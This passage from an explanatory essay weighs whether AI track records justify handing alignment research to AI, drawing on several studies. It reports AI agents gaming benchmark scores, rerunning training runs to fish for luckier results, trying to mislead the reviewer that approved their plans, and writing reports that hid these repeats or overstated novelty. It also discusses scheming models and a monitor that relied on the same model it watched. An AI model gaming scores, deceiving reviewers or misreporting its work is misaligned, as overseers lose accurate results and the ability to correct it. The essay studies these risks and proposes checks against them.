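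But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from each attempt. The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to overstate how good that method is. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for the highest of four human ideas. An error of that size can't explain a 60-point lead on deception, but the opportunity to experiment might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

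The study therefore shows that a long AI search beats a single human attempt, but not that AI would beat people who could also run 150 experiments. Few people could afford to run that many. The AI cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computer time for training, and the researchers paid the human participants $150.

Another test was closer to how developers might use AI in future, because a slightly weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The result is impressive, but the two models were almost equally capable, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit used to judge its success.

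In both studies, the AI also raised its scores in ways the researchers hadn't intended. In the earlier study, some copies found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the AI reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans.

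The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, so it doesn't account for the reported results. But the 2.4% rate includes only cheating that the monitor detected, and the monitor relied on the same model that was doing the research.

### Research without a ready-made method

The record looks very different when the AI has to decide what counts as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in Anthropic's August study, the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded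 the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. The AI had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled the authors' own. But it dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, it added caveats instead of changing direction. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

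Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. Still, the contrast with the August study is hard to dismiss because both studies used the same model. A developer who judged Opus 4.8 by how well it raised benchmark scores would have badly overestimated its ability to answer open-ended questions.

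Models don't always succeed even when they have a score to raise. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but this may understate what such models can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in this kind of research.

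The difference from Anthropic's studies may be that this task required a new idea. In the August study, the AI could build on published methods, and 98% of its attempts to reduce sycophancy used the same basic approach from earlier research. Its record there may mostly reflect skill at adapting and tuning methods people had already found.

The two models' reports were also misleading. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also made old or useless techniques sound new. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that the finished papers hid or misrepresented results. A track record based on an AI's own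 reports therefore can't be trusted without checks, even if some of those reports are honest.

These failures may soon be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a group that tests AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But in another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A new model might do well where Opus 4.8 failed, but it needs its own record on such questions.

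### Which research people can judge

A record is only as good as the grading behind it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can evaluate it:

- **Tasks with a number to raise** are the easiest, since anyone can see whether the number went up.
- **Normal science** requires people to judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory's predictions came true. Carlsmith thinks people have a "pretty good track record" of this.
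- **Conceptual research** is work that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle, at least for now, so people have to rely on thinking about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where he finds much less agreement and clear progress.

Carlsmith sees a lot of alignment research as normal science, and he is correspondingly optimistic about people's ability to evaluate it. This argument also relies on a track record, that of people evaluating science, so it depends on the reference class. Scientists built their good record over decades, during which later experiments exposed many of their mistakes. They may do worse when judging a large amount of AI-written research in a few weeks.

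*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI could lead developers to release a dangerous model even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive them. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to estimate the probability that the next isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. Developers can't test for scheming directly by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to interpret indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People may make systematic mistakes in judging such evidence, and an AI that learns from their approval will learn those mistakes.

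Human research has the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to find. Training rewards an AI for work that looks right to people, which removes only the errors that people notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. It can produce far more research than people have time to review, and some of its arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

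Suppose people and an AI each write 100 research reports. Twenty of the human reports contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 15 of these. Twelve of the AI's reports contain one, and reviewers catch four. The reviewers' records show error rates of 15% for people and 4% for the AI, although the reviewers missed eight of the AI's errors and only five of the people's. Collecting more reports wouldn't correct this bias, which arises whenever a scorer is more lenient to one side.

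### When good studies add up to a bad assessment

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that an assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies find no sign of it. Each study would always clear a harmless model but has a 50% chance of missing a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 1 in 1,024, and the probability that the new model is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

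But all ten studies might rely on the same assumption about how scheming would show itself. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and that every study would therefore miss the scheming, the probability of scheming falls only to about 2.5%. That is a hundred times higher than if the studies were independent, and no number of further studies that share the assumption could bring it below 2.4%.

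Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model are likely to share more of them because they have the same training. In most sciences, later results would eventually expose a shared mistake, but in alignment research, developers might discover it only after releasing a model they can't bring back under control.

Bowkis and colleagues show how such an assessment could go wrong, but not how often it would. They accept that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch, and the experts in Kirgis's study had no trouble finding them. The AI reviewers in that study found many of the same problems, but listed them among many minor ones and treated them all as about equally important. So AI can already help people find errors, but people still have to decide which ones matter.

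### Learning to do research that nobody can grade

If people's approval doesn't show that conceptual research is right, developers can't simply train an AI to do it well by rewarding work that people approve of. Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) replies that an AI may not need grades on such research, because what it learns from work that people can grade may carry over. That seems possible, since people also become researchers partly by practising on problems with known answers.

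Bowkis and colleagues explain that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Experts could grade the two open-ended questions, and Opus 4.8's success at raising scores didn't carry over to them.

Developers can at least run partial tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other things, using research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ends. The AI faces the same difficult judgements that researchers did, but time has made the answers checkable, as it will for Goldman's eclipse. Good results would make Clymer's reply more plausible for similar problems, but not for questions about systems unlike any that exist now.

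Jan Leike, a co-author of Anthropic's earlier study, aims for a model that people can trust more than themselves to do alignment research. This is a standard of optimality rather than reliability, because the model must do better than people but may still make mistakes. A track record could show that the model meets this standard where something other than human opinion, such as an experiment or a proof, settles who was right. Where human opinion is the only test, an AI that correctly disagrees with people will look wrong, and it could build a good record by flattering them with wrong answers.

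### Human researchers lack this record too

No person has aligned a system much more capable than people, so a developer who rejects AI for this task because it lacks a track record, but then relies on human researchers, is applying a double standard.

The open-ended studies are also weaker evidence about people than they seem. They show that the AI did badly, but not how much better most people would have done. Kirgis and colleagues compared the AI's papers with the standard of a leading conference, which many human papers also fail to meet. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and nobody measured what a typical researcher could have done in six days.

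There are still reasons to prefer people for the hardest judgements. Reviewers have long experience of the mistakes that human researchers make, and people with different training are less likely than copies of one model to make the same mistake. An AI that assesses its own successor may also have an interest in the result. These reasons support involving people, but they don't show that people's judgements will be good enough.

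Refusing to use AI is also risky. If AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while only people work on alignment, alignment research is likely to fall behind. That is a reason to want AI to do alignment research, but it doesn't make its work more trustworthy. Developers also have a third option, which is to delay building more capable systems until someone can assess them. Because of this option, being the better of two poor judges isn't enough to justify trusting an AI with the decision, just as it wasn't enough when the agency could keep its supplies on high ground.

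### How much of the work to hand over

Alignment research consists of many different tasks, and they meet the conditions for an argument from past success to very different degrees:

| Task | Does it repeat? | Can people check the result? | Can developers recover from a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures on benchmarks | Hundreds of times | Yes, with hidden tests | Yes, before release |
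| Writing and running experiments | Often | Mostly, by rerunning them | Yes |
| Predicting the results of experiments | Often | Yes, afterwards | Yes |
| Choosing questions and designing benchmarks | Sometimes | Partly, and often late | Usually, but mistakes affect later work |
| Deciding whether a more capable model is safe | Rarely | Not beforehand | Possibly not |

The record already supports giving AI most of the work in the first two rows. In the August study, 30 AI runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction, so people may add little by supplying the ideas. But Wen and colleagues found that giving each copy a different, vague starting point helped a lot, because otherwise the copies all tried similar methods.

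People contribute more by deciding what to measure. When Chen and colleagues had the AI raise its score on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Developers should therefore choose several benchmarks, keep at least one hidden, and test the winning method on a different model.

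They should also have people examine a random sample of the AI's work after it finishes. If 2.4% of attempts involve cheating that a careful person would recognise, examining 100 attempts gives a 91% chance of finding at least one case. At the rates in the August study, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as about 37 hours of the AI's, so examining a sample is far cheaper than examining everything.

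The third row offers a way to extend the record towards harder judgements. Human researchers and AI models could write down their predictions before each experiment, and developers could score them all on the same experiments. Developers could then use exponential weighting to decide how much influence each should have on later predictions of this kind. But a good record at predicting the results of honesty tests wouldn't show that those tests measure honesty.

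AI can propose research questions and benchmarks and criticise those that people propose, but its track record isn't yet good enough for it to make the final decisions. A flawed benchmark is especially harmful because an AI may then make hundreds of attempts to raise a score that measures the wrong thing.

The record doesn't support letting AI decide whether a more capable model is safe. Even a low error rate would be a serious problem if each generation of AI assessed the next. If every assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, there would be an 18% chance of at least one mistake in ten generations. People have no record that justifies confidence in their own assessments either, so developers need ways to limit the harm from a mistake, such as increasing capabilities in smaller steps and restricting what a new model can do until they have more evidence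 about it.
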